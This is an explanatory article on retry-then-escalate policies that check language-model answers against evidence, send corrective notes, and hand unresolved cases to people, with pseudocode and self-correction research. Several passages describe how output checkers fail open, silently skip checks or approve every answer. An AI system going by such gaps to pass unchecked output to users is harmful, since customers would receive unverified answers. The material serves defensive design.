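# Retry-then-escalate policies for hallucinating language models

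## What is a retry-then-escalate policy?

A retry-then-escalate policy is a procedure for handling the answers of a large language model, a program that writes text by predicting likely continuations. Because these models sometimes write falsehoods as fluently as facts, the procedure checks each answer against a body of evidence, such as a company's help pages or a set of medical guidelines, and sends it to the reader if it passes. Otherwise, the model gets a note on what was wrong and tries again. After a fixed number of failed tries, a person takes over the case.

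### A refund question

Suppose an online shop runs a support assistant built on a language model. A customer who has bought headphones asks how long she has to request a refund. The shop's software finds the one-page refund policy and puts it into the model's prompt (the text the model receives as input) together with her question. According to the policy, customers can request refunds on unused items through a form on the website, and the shop pays approved refunds within ten working days. The policy gives no deadline for requesting a refund.

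The assistant answers, "You can request a refund within 30 days of purchase," but nothing on the page supports this. Thirty days is a common refund window in retail, so the model's training text presumably contained it many times, and the customer has no particular reason to doubt it. The answer is a hallucination, a statement by a model that is false or unsupported by its evidence.

The answer goes to a checker before the customer sees it. The checker, which many papers call a "verifier", decides whether the answer is grounded, meaning that the evidence supplied supports every factual claim in it. A checker can be a rule, a program, another model or some combination of these. Here the checker finds no sentence on the page that supports "30 days", so it rejects the answer.

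The software then sends the model a new request with a corrective note that states what was wrong with the last answer. The note might read: "The answer gives a 30-day limit for requesting a refund. The policy page contains no such limit. Answer only from the page, and say so if the page does not settle the question." This new attempt is called a retry. Without the note, it would be plain resampling, which repeats the same question and relies on randomness in text generation to produce a different answer. A developer can turn that randomness off. Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) point out in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of ways to couple language models with executable rules, that a model at "temperature zero" gives the same reply to the same input, so asking again unchanged achieves nothing.

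The notes sent with a retry vary widely in detail. In *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026), an experiment on models that answer questions from structured databases, a model whose answer was rejected received one of two messages. The specific message identified the constraint that the model's query had broken and the part of the query responsible. The generic message was "Please re-check your answer", which is close to plain resampling.

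In the shop example, the second answer is "You must request your refund within ten working days." This time the number is on the page, but it is the shop's deadline for paying the refund. Replacing one error with another is an example of correction harm, which occurs when a retry adds a new error or makes a correct statement wrong. The checker rejects the second answer too. The shop has set its retry limit, the largest number of retries allowed, at one, so the policy escalates the case by handing it to an employee. She receives the question, the page, both rejected answers and the reasons for rejecting them. She finds a 14-day window for requesting refunds in the shop's terms of sale, which nobody had loaded into the assistant, and writes to the customer.

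The model could have given a better second answer: "The policy page does not give a deadline for requesting a refund." An answer like this, which says that the evidence does not settle the question, is called an abstention. It would have passed the check but left the customer without her deadline, so whoever designs the retry-then-escalate policy has to decide whether to send abstentions to customers or escalate them.

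The description above assumes that the checker judges every answer correctly, but the checker can reject a correct, grounded answer (a false alarm) or accept a hallucinated one (a miss).

A similar real case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced prices for people flying after a death in the family. The chatbot said Moffatt could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Its answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out applications after travel. The tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what the chatbot had told Moffatt and ordered it to pay C$812.02. (Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have used a language model.) In February 2023, almost three months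 after Moffatt bought the tickets, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". A retry-then-escalate policy checks an answer before it is sent, when catching an error can still help the customer.

### Grounded is not the same as true

The checker in the refund case compares an answer only with a page, so it can accept a false answer that matches the page or reject a true one that doesn't.

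| What the page contains | The shop's actual deadline | The assistant's answer | Grounded? | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 14 days | 30 days | No | No |
| No deadline | 30 days | 30 days | No | Yes |
| 60 days (an outdated page) | 14 days | 60 days | Yes | No |
| 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | Yes | Yes |

The top two rows have the same page and the same answer. Only the shop's actual deadline differs, and the checker has no access to it, so it must accept both answers or reject both. In the third row, the checker applies its standard correctly and accepts the answer, but the customer misses her deadline by weeks. Retrying can't fix this, so somebody has to replace the page.

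Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, gives the distinction a formal statement. Write $K(r)$ for the set of claims in a response $r$, and $E^*$ for everything that follows from the evidence $E$ by permitted steps of reasoning. The response is grounded when $K(r) \subseteq E^*$. The true answer appears nowhere in that expression, so a program can decide groundedness without knowing the truth, as long as the response makes finitely many claims and some procedure settles, for any claim, whether it follows from the evidence. (A database with explicit rules can meet that condition. For a page of ordinary English it is much harder, which is one reason checkers make mistakes.)

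Karpowicz also proves that neither truth nor groundedness implies the other, and gives an example of each mismatch. In the first, a model is given documents about Australia's population and largest cities, but nothing about its government. Its answer that the capital is Canberra is true but ungrounded. In the second, a model is given a source in which water boils at 100 °C at every altitude, and it repeats that figure for the summit of Everest. This answer is grounded but false, because water boils there at about 70 °C.

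Researchers disagree about which of these failures count as hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) describes how the term shifted from meaning text without a basis in the model's input to meaning text that is wrong about the world. *HalluLens* (2025) instead defines hallucination as inconsistency with the user's input or the training data, and treats errors against established world knowledge as a separate category, factuality.

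The choice of definition changes the measured hallucination rate. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) compares two criteria for labelling an answer against a short reference text. Under the factual criterion, an answer hallucinates if it contains a claim that the reference contradicts, or one that is verifiable and false. Under the faithfulness criterion, a claim that the reference doesn't support is enough. The two criteria agree that a correct answer with nothing added is not a hallucination, and that a wrong answer, or a correct one with a false detail added, is. They differ on a correct answer that adds a true detail the reference lacks, which only the faithfulness criterion counts as a hallucination. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which criterion was used. The refund case uses the broad definition, which covers both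 false and unsupported claims.

### Timeouts, blocking and self-revision

Programmers already use "retry" for something else. Microsoft's *Retry pattern*, a page of design guidance for cloud software, describes how to repeat an operation that failed because of a temporary fault, such as a lost connection or a timeout. The program sends the same request again, usually after a delay, and gives up after a set number of attempts. This works because the fault lies outside the request and tends to clear by itself. Microsoft cautions that the pattern may not suit other kinds of failure, such as errors in an application's business logic. It may not suit an invented refund deadline either, because the page will still not contain a deadline after the delay.

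Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation*, the documentation of a software library for checking model outputs, mostly separates failed calls from rejected answers. After a timeout or a rate limit, the library repeats the call with growing delays. When an answer fails a check, the developer can choose an action named REASK, which sends a new prompt containing information about the failed check. The separation is incomplete because the library also automatically repeats a call when the reply has the wrong structure. Handschuh and colleagues are stricter and say the system must record a failed call and a rejected answer as different results. If timeouts count towards the retry limit, a busy server will cause the system to send people cases that the model could not answer because its calls never went through.

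Blocking is simpler than either. Guardrails AI's REFRAIN action withholds the output and returns nothing. The customer would not see the 30-day claim, and there would be no second attempt to make matters worse, but she would still have no answer. A related action, EXCEPTION, raises an error that the developer's code must handle. Guardrails AI recommends this over REASK as applications grow more complex, because the code can then treat different failures differently. It could retry some with a note and send others to a person, so a developer can build the whole policy on top of blocking.

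A model may also revise its own draft unprompted. Models trained to reason at length sometimes write something like "wait, let's re-evaluate" partway through and change course. At that point, nothing outside the model has found a fault, and the model has no new evidence. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for such shifts in more than a million reasoning traces on maths problems, cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. The shifts appeared in about 6% of traces and generally did not improve accuracy. But accuracy rose when the researchers added a cue to reconsider on problems where the model's word choices showed high uncertainty. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, so the percentages may not carry over to larger ones. The added cue was not a corrective note, because it contained no information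 about what was wrong.

### Where the idea came from

*Check Your Facts and Try Again* (Peng, Galley and colleagues, 2023) describes LLM-Augmenter, an early system from Microsoft Research with most of the parts of a retry-then-escalate policy. LLM-Augmenter retrieves evidence, asks ChatGPT for a draft, and scores the draft against the evidence. If the score is too low, it adds a feedback message to the next prompt and tries again, repeating this until a draft passes. One test used customer service questions, with FAQs and user reviews as evidence, and Peng and colleagues reported that feedback brought the answers closer to that evidence.

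The score in those conversation tests measured word overlap, which is a weak stand-in for support. The shop assistant's second answer, which took "ten working days" from the page, might well have scored high. The rule-based note was generic: "The response is inconsistent with the knowledge. Please generate again." The note in the paper's opening illustration is more specific. The draft there credited a football club with 12 international titles, and the feedback was that the evidence has no information about the number of titles. Like the invented 30 days, the 12 titles had no support in the evidence.

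*Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a deployed system that, unlike LLM-Augmenter, can escalate to a person. The delivery company DoorDash runs an assistant for its couriers that draws on help articles. A similarity test that takes little compute compares each answer with passages from the articles, and a language model checks the answers that fail. Answers that fail both checks do not reach the courier. The system can retry, but retries are slow and bad answers relatively few, so Jia and colleagues suggest defaulting to human agents. They credit the whole safeguard with a 90% cut in hallucinations. It is unclear how much of that came from retries, because withholding a bad answer and passing the courier to a human also lowers the count.

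Retrying and then escalating is now standard advice. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* recommends limiting retries and handing over to a person once the system exceeds the limit. Handschuh and colleagues list the loop as "Critique and Repair", in which the system classifies the fault, states it, asks again a limited number of times, and then escalates to a person or a stronger model.

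### What the policy assumes

The policy rests on two claims: that the note makes the next answer better, and that the person catches what remains.

A better answer has to be more than an accepted one. In the refund case, a model told that "the page contains no such limit" should abstain or find the sentence that does bear on the question. It could also give another number, as it did, or an answer vague enough to pass. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) warns that an answer that eventually passes is not necessarily correct.

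The employee sees only the cases in which the checker rejected every attempt. If it had accepted "ten working days", the customer would have received a wrong deadline and the employee would never have heard of it. Handschuh and colleagues list this failure separately, as "plausible but wrong", and note that nothing in the reply itself reveals it. When a case does reach the employee, she needs something the assistant lacked, which in the example was the terms of sale. With only the refund page, she would have been no more able than the model to name the deadline.

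## How does the loop run, step by step?

A retry-then-escalate policy is a small state machine. Each case is in one of a few states, and fixed rules decide which state comes next. The table lists the states and what the system should store in each, so that someone can later work out why a customer received a particular answer.

| State | What the system does | What it stores | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
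| Generate | Sends the question, the evidence and any corrective note to the model | The complete request, the model's name and settings, the time, the reply | Split, or Escalate if no reply arrives |
| Split | Breaks the reply into separate factual claims | The claims | Check |
| Check | Compares each claim with the evidence | A verdict and a reason for each claim | Release or Abstain if the answer passes, Classify if it fails, Escalate if the checker does not run |
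| Classify | Identifies the kind of failure and the claim at fault | The kind and the claim | Write note, or Escalate if the problem repeats or no retries remain |
| Write note | Turns the failure into a corrective note | The note and the number of retries so far | Generate |
| Release | Sends the answer | The answer and the version of the evidence | End |
| Abstain | Tells the customer that the evidence does not settle the question | The answer and the version of the evidence | End |
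| Escalate | Passes the case to a person | The reason for stopping | End |

The same logic in pseudocode:

```
function handle(question, evidence, retry_limit):
    retries = 0
    draft, note, last_problem = none, none, none

    loop:
        draft = call_model(question, evidence, draft, note)
        save(question, evidence, note, draft)
        if draft == FAILED_CALL:
            return escalate("the model did not reply")

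        claims = split(draft)
        result = check(draft, claims, evidence)
        save(claims, result)
        if result == FAILED_CALL:
            return escalate("the checker did not run")
        if result == PASS:
            if is_abstention(draft): return abstain(draft)
            return release(draft)

        problem = classify(result)     # kind of failure + claim at fault
        if problem == last_problem:
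            return escalate("same problem twice")
        if retries == retry_limit:
            return escalate("retry limit reached")

        note = write_note(problem)
        last_problem = problem
        retries = retries + 1
```

In the refund case, the retry limit is one. The draft with "30 days" fails, the system writes a note, and `retries` goes from zero to one. The draft with "ten working days" fails for a different reason, so it doesn't trigger the repetition test. It does trigger the limit test, and the case goes to the employee. The limit test comes after the check, so the system checks every draft it generates.

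Splitting an answer into claims matters more when the answer is longer. "You can request a refund on unused items within 30 days, using the form on our website" contains three claims, and the page supports two of them. A checker that judges each claim separately can identify the 30-day limit as the unsupported one, and the note can be limited to that claim.

`check` should return PASS only if the draft contains at least one claim and the evidence supports every claim. If the splitter breaks and returns an empty list, most programming languages will evaluate "every claim has support" as true, and a blank reply would then go out as a fully checked answer.

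### What the system resends

A model generally retains nothing between calls, so the retry has to include the question, the evidence, the rejected answer and the note. Without the evidence, a note saying that a deadline isn't on the page is little use, because the model can no longer see the page. *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, the documentation for a checking service from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a template for this request. The template contains the rejected answer, the claims the checker extracted, the rules those claims contradict, and an instruction to rewrite. AWS also tells developers always to include the source documents or the policy rules.

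Rejected drafts should be logged but kept out of the conversation history. The *Quickstart* for OpenAI's library of checks tells developers to add messages to the history only after they pass, because everything in the history goes back to the model on every later turn. That warning is about blocked user messages, but it also applies to a rejected draft that says "30 days", which the model could reuse when the customer asks a follow-up question.

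The note is also what makes the new request different from the old one, and at low temperature that is essential. A model assigns a score $z_i$ to each candidate for the next word and converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose "30" is nine times as likely as "14" at temperature $T = 1$. At $T = 0.2$, it is $9^5$, or about 59,000, times as likely. At temperature zero, the software picks the top-scoring word each time, so the same request tends to produce the same answer, though small rounding differences on the server can occasionally change a word. A corrective note changes the input, which changes the scores.

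A cache can also make a retry return the same reply, at any temperature. The rule engine that Handschuh and colleagues use stores every reply with its date, model and messages, and replays it whenever an identical request arrives, until someone asks for a refresh. This helps with auditing because anyone can repeat a run without calling the model, but plain resampling there would return the stored hallucination.

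### Six kinds of failure

In Handschuh and colleagues' "Critique and Repair" pattern, rules sort each failure into one of six kinds, because different kinds need different responses. The examples below apply these kinds to the refund assistant.

| Kind of failure | Example | Response in the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | The software expects a structured record and gets loose text | Ask again and state the problem, up to a limit |
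| Not grounded | "You can request a refund within 30 days" | Reject the statement and give the reason |
| Not allowed | The assistant promises a refund that only staff may approve | Refuse, and give the model the reason on its next turn |
| Incomplete | The answer omits the condition that the item be unused | Work out what is missing and treat the answer as unknown |
| Failed call | The model does not reply in time | Stop and record the reason |
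| Plausible but wrong | "You must request your refund within ten working days" | None based on the reply alone; use evidence, a second reader or a person |

The pattern stops when a call fails and never records the failure as an "unclear" answer. Stopping at once is stricter than necessary. AWS's reliability guidance *AGENTREL07-BP02 Enable automatic recovery from agent execution failures* recommends repeating the call after a temporary fault, such as an overloaded server, but not after a permanent one, such as a missing permission. In the pseudocode, these repeats would happen inside `call_model`, with their own counter.

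No check on the reply alone can detect a "plausible but wrong" answer, because a true one could look exactly the same.

How much added evidence helps depends on what the checker compares. When a claim comes with a quotation, Handschuh and colleagues' software can test whether the quotation appears word for word in the source and whether the claimed value appears in the quotation. The "ten working days" answer would pass both tests. The checker in the refund case rejected that answer only because it also checked what the quoted sentence was about.

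The same catalogue records a run that went wrong in a similar way. A model had to suggest causes for a 40-franc gap between a company's ledger and its bank statement, and a rule kept every cause whose amount was 40. Four of the five suggestions passed, including an unrecorded deposit, which would have moved the balance in the wrong direction. Handschuh and colleagues say they list this sixth kind so that nobody mistakes a passed check for protection against it.

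### When to stop retrying

The program stops retrying after a fixed number of attempts, or earlier if the checker returns the same message twice in a row, which Handschuh and colleagues call "stalled". In one recorded run, a model drafted a rule without its final full stop. The program included the checker's message, "expected '.'", in the next request, and the new draft passed. If the new draft had produced the same message, the program would have stopped, even with attempts remaining.

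Stopping early when a message repeats makes sense because sending it again is unlikely to help. The model may have failed to correct a real error, or the checker may have wrongly flagged a correct answer that the model then kept, and a person can tell which happened.

How well the rule works depends on what the software compares. Peng and colleagues' LLM-Augmenter used the same generic note for every inconsistent answer, so comparing notes would end the loop after one failed retry, even if the model had made progress. If a model writes the explanations, the wording changes each time and the rule never triggers. Comparing the kind of failure and the claim at fault, as the pseudocode does, avoids both problems. But the pseudocode compares each error only with the previous one, so it misses a model that alternates between two errors, such as "30 days", then "ten working days", then "30 days"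 again. Comparing each error with all earlier ones would catch this.

Developers also need to know whether a limit includes the first draft. In Handschuh and colleagues' program, `maxAttempts` includes it, so a value of three allows two retries. Other tools count only the retries.

### When the checker itself fails

A checker can time out, crash, or return "unclear". None of these outcomes shows that the answer is grounded, so the policy must not release it. Engineers call this failing closed. In the pseudocode, a timeout or crash leads straight to escalation. An "unclear" verdict is not a PASS, so it leads to a retry, although a designer could reasonably send it to a person instead.

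Handschuh and colleagues build this into a separate pattern, "Fail-Safe Union", for combining several checks. A payment system, for example, ranks its outcomes from release to hold to block and applies the strictest verdict from any check. A check that gives no usable verdict counts as "hold". The paper describes two systems connected with an October 2026 hackathon, one of which mistakenly recorded an unreachable judge model as "yes" and the other an unreadable reply as "clean". Such mistakes are easy to miss because the system behaves well in testing and starts approving everything when the checker goes down.

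The strict approach causes some false alarms. One hackathon team tested a small model and a set of coded checks on 500 synthetic invoices, 300 of which the system should have refused. The model alone paid 178 of those 300, the coded checks alone paid 89, and the strict combination paid none. The combination also held 7 of the 200 legitimate invoices, while the model alone held 2. It did less well on a blind set of 600 bad invoices, where it paid 29 before the team added further checks. These figures show the benefit of following the strictest check, but they don't isolate the effect of a check failing to run.

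A system that fails closed sends every case to people during an outage. Handschuh and colleagues offer a milder variant for systems where this is not feasible. If the model-based check is down, the system applies only the coded rules and records that the model was unavailable.

Some current tools fail open by default. If a check in OpenAI's library cannot run, for instance because the developer mistyped a model name, the library reports that the check found no violation and continues. OpenAI calls this "Fail-Safe Mode", though Handschuh and colleagues use the term to mean nearly the opposite. Developers have to turn on a stricter setting to get an error instead.

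Amazon's service can skip a check without raising an error. When a developer sends plain text through one of its interfaces without marking the part to check, the request succeeds but no Automated Reasoning check runs. The only sign is a usage counter that reads zero. AWS tells developers to confirm that the counter is above zero, and a policy that fails closed should do this for every answer.

CrewAI is a framework for building groups of AI agents. Its *Hallucination Guardrail* documents a paid feature that scores an answer from 0 to 10 against reference text and explains any failure. The open-source version has a component with the same name, but according to CrewAI's test code, it approves every answer, even when the threshold is set to 9 out of 10. A retry loop that relies on this component will therefore never trigger a retry.

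### A legal compliance agent

*An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) describes a complete loop in enough detail to trace every call. The agent judges whether a text complies with thirteen legal instruments, from the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms to a Trois-Rivières planning by-law. Its control logic is the same as that of a loop for hallucination, except that it checks for legal compliance and corrects a text that the user supplies.

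A language model scores the text from 0 to 1 and explains the score. Text that scores above 0.80 passes after this one call. A score of 0.80 or lower starts a loop of up to three iterations. Each iteration scores the current text and ends the loop if the text passes. If the text fails, the model receives it with the explanation of the failure and rewrites it. After the loop, the agent scores the final text once more, then writes a short compliance label and an explanation for non-specialists. If it has marked the case for escalation, it also drafts a summary for a human reviewer, with high priority for scores below 0.40 and medium priority otherwise.

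Counting the calls gives four possible paths for a flagged text:

| What happens in the loop | Model calls |
|---|---|
| The same text passes when the agent scores it again | 5 |
| The first rewrite passes | 7 |
| The second rewrite passes | 9 |
| The agent writes a third rewrite and escalates | 11 |

The loop begins by rescoring a text that has just failed, so a case can finish in the minimum of five calls only if the model scores the same text differently the second time. Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault acknowledge that this scoring call is redundant.

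They also acknowledge a more serious flaw. The agent decides whether to escalate based on the last score it recorded before the final rewrite. It writes a third rewrite only when that score is a fail, so every case with a third rewrite goes to a person, even if the rewrite fixed the problem. The third rewrite can improve the text the reviewer receives, but it never reduces the number of cases to review. Moving the escalation decision to after the final scoring call would fix this without adding any model calls.

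The agent also makes little use of evidence. The scoring prompt contains one summary, made when the agent starts up, of the three passages in the 847-passage corpus that best match the query "what are the key points of this document?" Every text is scored with this same summary rather than with the provisions relevant to it. The rewriting step receives only the explanation of the score, with no legal text. When a case escalates, the agent returns the record to the calling program and prints it, but does not put it in a queue, so the surrounding software has to get it to a reviewer.

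Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault tested only the scoring step, not the full loop. It correctly classified all fifteen of the short statements by fictional governments that they used. They acknowledge that most of the violations were blunt and that fifteen out of fifteen is compatible with a true accuracy of about 80%. Every score was at most 0.05 or at least 0.88, so the results don't show how well the step classifies texts near the threshold. They also did not measure how often a rewrite passes or whether it keeps the original meaning. Complying with the law can require changing that meaning. For example, one test statement announces a total embargo on medicine exports, including essential medicines for civilians, and a compliant version would have to announce a different policy.

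### How three toolkits run the loop

Developers rarely write the whole loop from scratch. Guardrails AI, Amazon Bedrock (the AWS service that includes Automated Reasoning checks) and CrewAI each supply part of it, with different defaults.

| | Guardrails AI | Amazon Bedrock | CrewAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the retries | The library | The developer's code | The framework |
| Limit | 1 retry by default | No built-in limit; AWS describes 2–5 iterations as typical | 3 retries by default |
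| Feedback to the model | The check's error message | The rejected answer, the finding and the rules | The check's error message |
| When retries run out | Returns a result marked as failed | The developer decides; AWS suggests the best answer with a warning, or a default message | Raises an error |

In all three, escalation to a person is something the developer has to add.

According to Guardrails AI's *Guards*, the reference for the library's main component, if the last re-ask fails, the library returns an output that may be invalid and a flag, `validation_passed`, set to false. Code that reads the output and ignores the flag can therefore send a rejected answer to the customer. The result also contains the re-ask that the library would have sent next, which is worth passing to a person because it describes what was wrong with the last answer. For structured replies, the developer can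 choose whether a re-ask regenerates the whole record or only the incorrect values. The second option leaves less room for correction harm.

Guardrails AI can also repair an answer without a retry. Its FIX action edits the answer in code, and one of the library's checks uses it to delete sentences that the check estimates to be hallucinated. This works for a long answer with one bad sentence, but in the refund case it would delete the entire reply. FIX_REASK tries such an edit first, checks the result, and asks the model again only if the edited answer still fails. FIX, FIX_REASK and REASK don't work with streaming, where the customer sees the words as the model writes them, because the software must check the whole answer before showing any of it.

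Amazon's checks test answers against formal rules rather than a page of text. The developer first turns a policy into these rules. The service then translates each question and answer into logical statements. In AWS's example, an employee who has worked full-time for two years asks about parental leave, and the assistant replies that she is eligible. The service records `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 24` as premises and `eligibleForParentalLeave = true` as the claim, and tests whether the claim follows from the premises and the rules.

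The outcome is one of seven findings, and only two lead naturally to a rewrite. An "invalid" answer contradicts the rules, and a "satisfiable" one is correct only under conditions it doesn't mention. If the premises contradict each other or the wording is ambiguous, AWS recommends asking the user, because rewriting can't supply a fact that only the user knows. The pseudocode has no step for this, but one could be useful in a support assistant. If the input is too complex to analyse, AWS advises breaking it up or returning a fallback message.

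A "valid" finding covers only the claims that the service could translate. It lists the others separately, so a valid answer can still contain an unchecked sentence. When the service can't translate anything, it treats the content as off-topic, and AWS suggests either serving the answer without this check or relying on other checks. A policy that fails closed should not serve the answer unchecked.

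AWS's diagram of the rewriting loop repeats the legal agent's mistake. It puts the iteration-limit test between the rewrite and the next check, so software built exactly as drawn never checks its last rewrite. AWS also suggests returning the best response with a warning, which is weaker than escalation. The customer with the headphones would get a deadline that the checker had rejected, and would have to decide for herself how seriously to take the warning. AWS's reliability guidance has better advice, which is to move to a fallback or to human review once retries run out.

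CrewAI accepts a check written either as a Python function or as a plain-language description, which the agent's own model applies. When a check fails, the error text goes back to the agent as the corrective note. In one of the documentation's examples, the function catches any crash in its own code and returns a rejection with the message "Unexpected error during validation". The answer doesn't pass, so the check fails closed, but the crash uses up a retry and the model receives a request to fix an error that is not in its answer. The function should instead raise the crash as an error, as happens in a test from CrewAI's own code when a model-based check breaks down. The developer's program can then rerun the check on the same answer or pass the case to a person with the real reason attached.

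## Can a model correct itself without outside evidence?

The simplest version of the policy has no separate checker. After each draft, the software sends the model a note such as "Check your answer", and the same model either keeps the draft or rewrites it. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. The note doesn't identify any error, and the software sends it whether or not the draft contains one, so the model may rewrite correct drafts as well as hallucinated ones.

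Most studies of self-correction measure accuracy on questions with known answers, not whether the evidence supports the answer. Many of the errors they count are in arithmetic or logic, so a good result on maths problems may not carry over to made-up facts, such as an invented refund deadline.

### The 2023 experiments

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, published the best-known negative result. They tested models on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), multiple-choice common-sense questions (CommonSenseQA), and HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts that the models had to recall from memory. Each model answered, then went through up to two rounds of reviewing its answer and answering again with the review in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

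| Model and test | First answer | After two self-reviews | Retrying only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, maths | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, maths | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

The last column shows results from the method used in earlier, more optimistic studies. Researchers in those studies used the known right answers to stop each loop as soon as the model was correct, so a retry could never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Without those answers, the gains disappeared. On a multiple-choice test, this method would also raise the score of random guessing, because each rejection rules out an option.

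The size of the fall varied with the model, the test and the wording of the review request. GPT-3.5 lost 34 points on the common-sense questions. Huang and colleagues suggest this may be because the wrong options look relevant and the request for a review pushes the model towards one of them. GPT-4 answered six fewer of 100 HotpotQA questions correctly. The researchers also tried three wordings of the request on GPT-4-Turbo. None raised its score, and the mildest lowered it by one question in 200 on each of the other two tests.

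Huang and colleagues also traced one published gain to a weak first prompt. An earlier study had reported that self-correction raised scores from 44% to 67% on a test that required a text to include certain concepts, but its review request described the task more fully than its original prompt did. When Huang and colleagues improved the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered that to 75.1%.

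Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues surveyed this research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) and found no earlier work in which feedback from a prompted model led to successful self-correction on general tasks. Correction did work with reliable outside feedback, after large-scale training for it, or on tasks unusually well suited to it, such as those whose answers split into parts. A shop assistant that gets only "Check your answer" has no outside feedback, and a one-sentence answer about a deadline hardly splits into parts.

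### Fixing and spoiling

Accuracy before and after a revision hides two opposite changes. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, separates them with two rates, and Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), arrived at the same formula independently. Let $A$ be the share of answers that are right before the revision. Let $c$ be the share of wrong answers that the revision fixes, and $g$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The new accuracy is

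$$A' = A(1-g) + (1-A)c$$

The first term counts the right answers that survive, and the second the wrong answers that the revision fixes.

Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, with $c = 0.40$ and $g = 0.05$. The revision fixes 40 of the 100 wrong answers and spoils 45 of the 900 right ones. Accuracy falls from 0.900 to 0.895, although the model fixes wrong answers at eight times the rate at which it spoils right ones. The same two rates give very different results from other starting points:

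| Right before, per 1,000 | Fixed | Spoiled | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 160 | 30 | 730 |
| 800 | 80 | 40 | 840 |
| 900 | 40 | 45 | 895 |
| 980 | 8 | 49 | 939 |

Subtracting $A$ from both sides gives the break-even condition:

$$A' - A = (1-A)c - Ag$$

This is positive only if

$$\frac{c}{g} > \frac{A}{1-A}$$

For revision to raise accuracy, the fixing rate must be more than 9 times the spoiling rate when the model is already 90% accurate, and more than 49 times when it is 98% accurate. Reitich argues that a revision step that helps a mediocre system can therefore make a good one less accurate, even if both rates stay the same.

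If the software repeats the revision and the rates stay constant, accuracy settles at the level $A^*$ where fixes and losses cancel out:

$$(1-A^*)c = A^*g \quad\Rightarrow\quad A^* = \frac{c}{c+g}$$

In the example, $A^* = 0.40/0.45 \approx 0.889$. Each round multiplies the distance from $A^*$ by $1-c-g$, which is 0.55 here, so after $t$ rounds

$$A_t = A^* + (1-c-g)^t(A_0 - A^*)$$

With repeated self-correction, a model whose accuracy starts at 0.900 falls to 0.895, then 0.892, and continues towards 0.889, while one that starts at 0.600 rises through 0.730 and 0.802 towards the same value. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2025) derives a curve of the same form.

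Constant rates are a strong assumption, because models tend to fix the easy errors first. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, gave the model DeepSeek-Chat up to three rounds to fix its 30 wrong answers to maths problems. It fixed six, with little progress after the first round. At a constant rate of one in five per round, it would have fixed about 15.

The rates also change with the questions. In one of Reitich's tests, a model solved arithmetic problems while it could see another model's worked solution. Rates measured on some of the problems predicted accuracy on a similar mix to within one percentage point on average, but the predictions were off by about seven points when all the problems had the same level of complexity. A developer using the formula should therefore measure both rates on the questions customers ask.

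Published accuracy figures rarely let readers work out how many wrong answers a model fixed and how many right answers it spoiled. In Huang and colleagues' maths test, GPT-4 had 191 of 200 answers right before its first self-review and 183 after it. Reitich calculates that the review spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers, since only 9 answers were wrong to begin with. It could have fixed anywhere from none to all of those 9.

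Adding a checker changes which answers face revision, and the formula then has to include the checker's own mistakes.

### Reasoning problems

When a strong model tries to correct itself, it has few errors to fix and may change some of its many right answers to wrong ones. Liu and Meng tested seven models on two sets of maths problems and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. With repeated self-correction, OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 percentage points in accuracy, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini had no net change. GPT-5 was among the models that lost accuracy.

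The models that avoided a loss all spoiled fewer than 0.5% of their right answers. Liu and Meng describe this as a sharp boundary, but the formula contains no such constant. The 90% model in the example could spoil up to 4.4% of its right answers without a loss. But for a model that is right 98% of the time and fixes a fifth of its errors, the limit is about 0.4%, so 0.5% is a sensible warning level for very accurate systems.

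Liu and Meng also gave GPT-4o-mini a prompt that made it verify its answer first. The spoiling rate fell from 2% to zero, and accuracy rose by 0.2 points instead of falling by 6.2. The gain was small because the model still fixed very few errors.

Li compared DeepSeek-Chat with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, on 500 of the harder grade-school maths problems. Asked once to verify and correct their wrong answers, the models fixed these shares:

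| Model | Right at first | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.4% | 45 of 168 (27%) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 43 of 148 (29%) |

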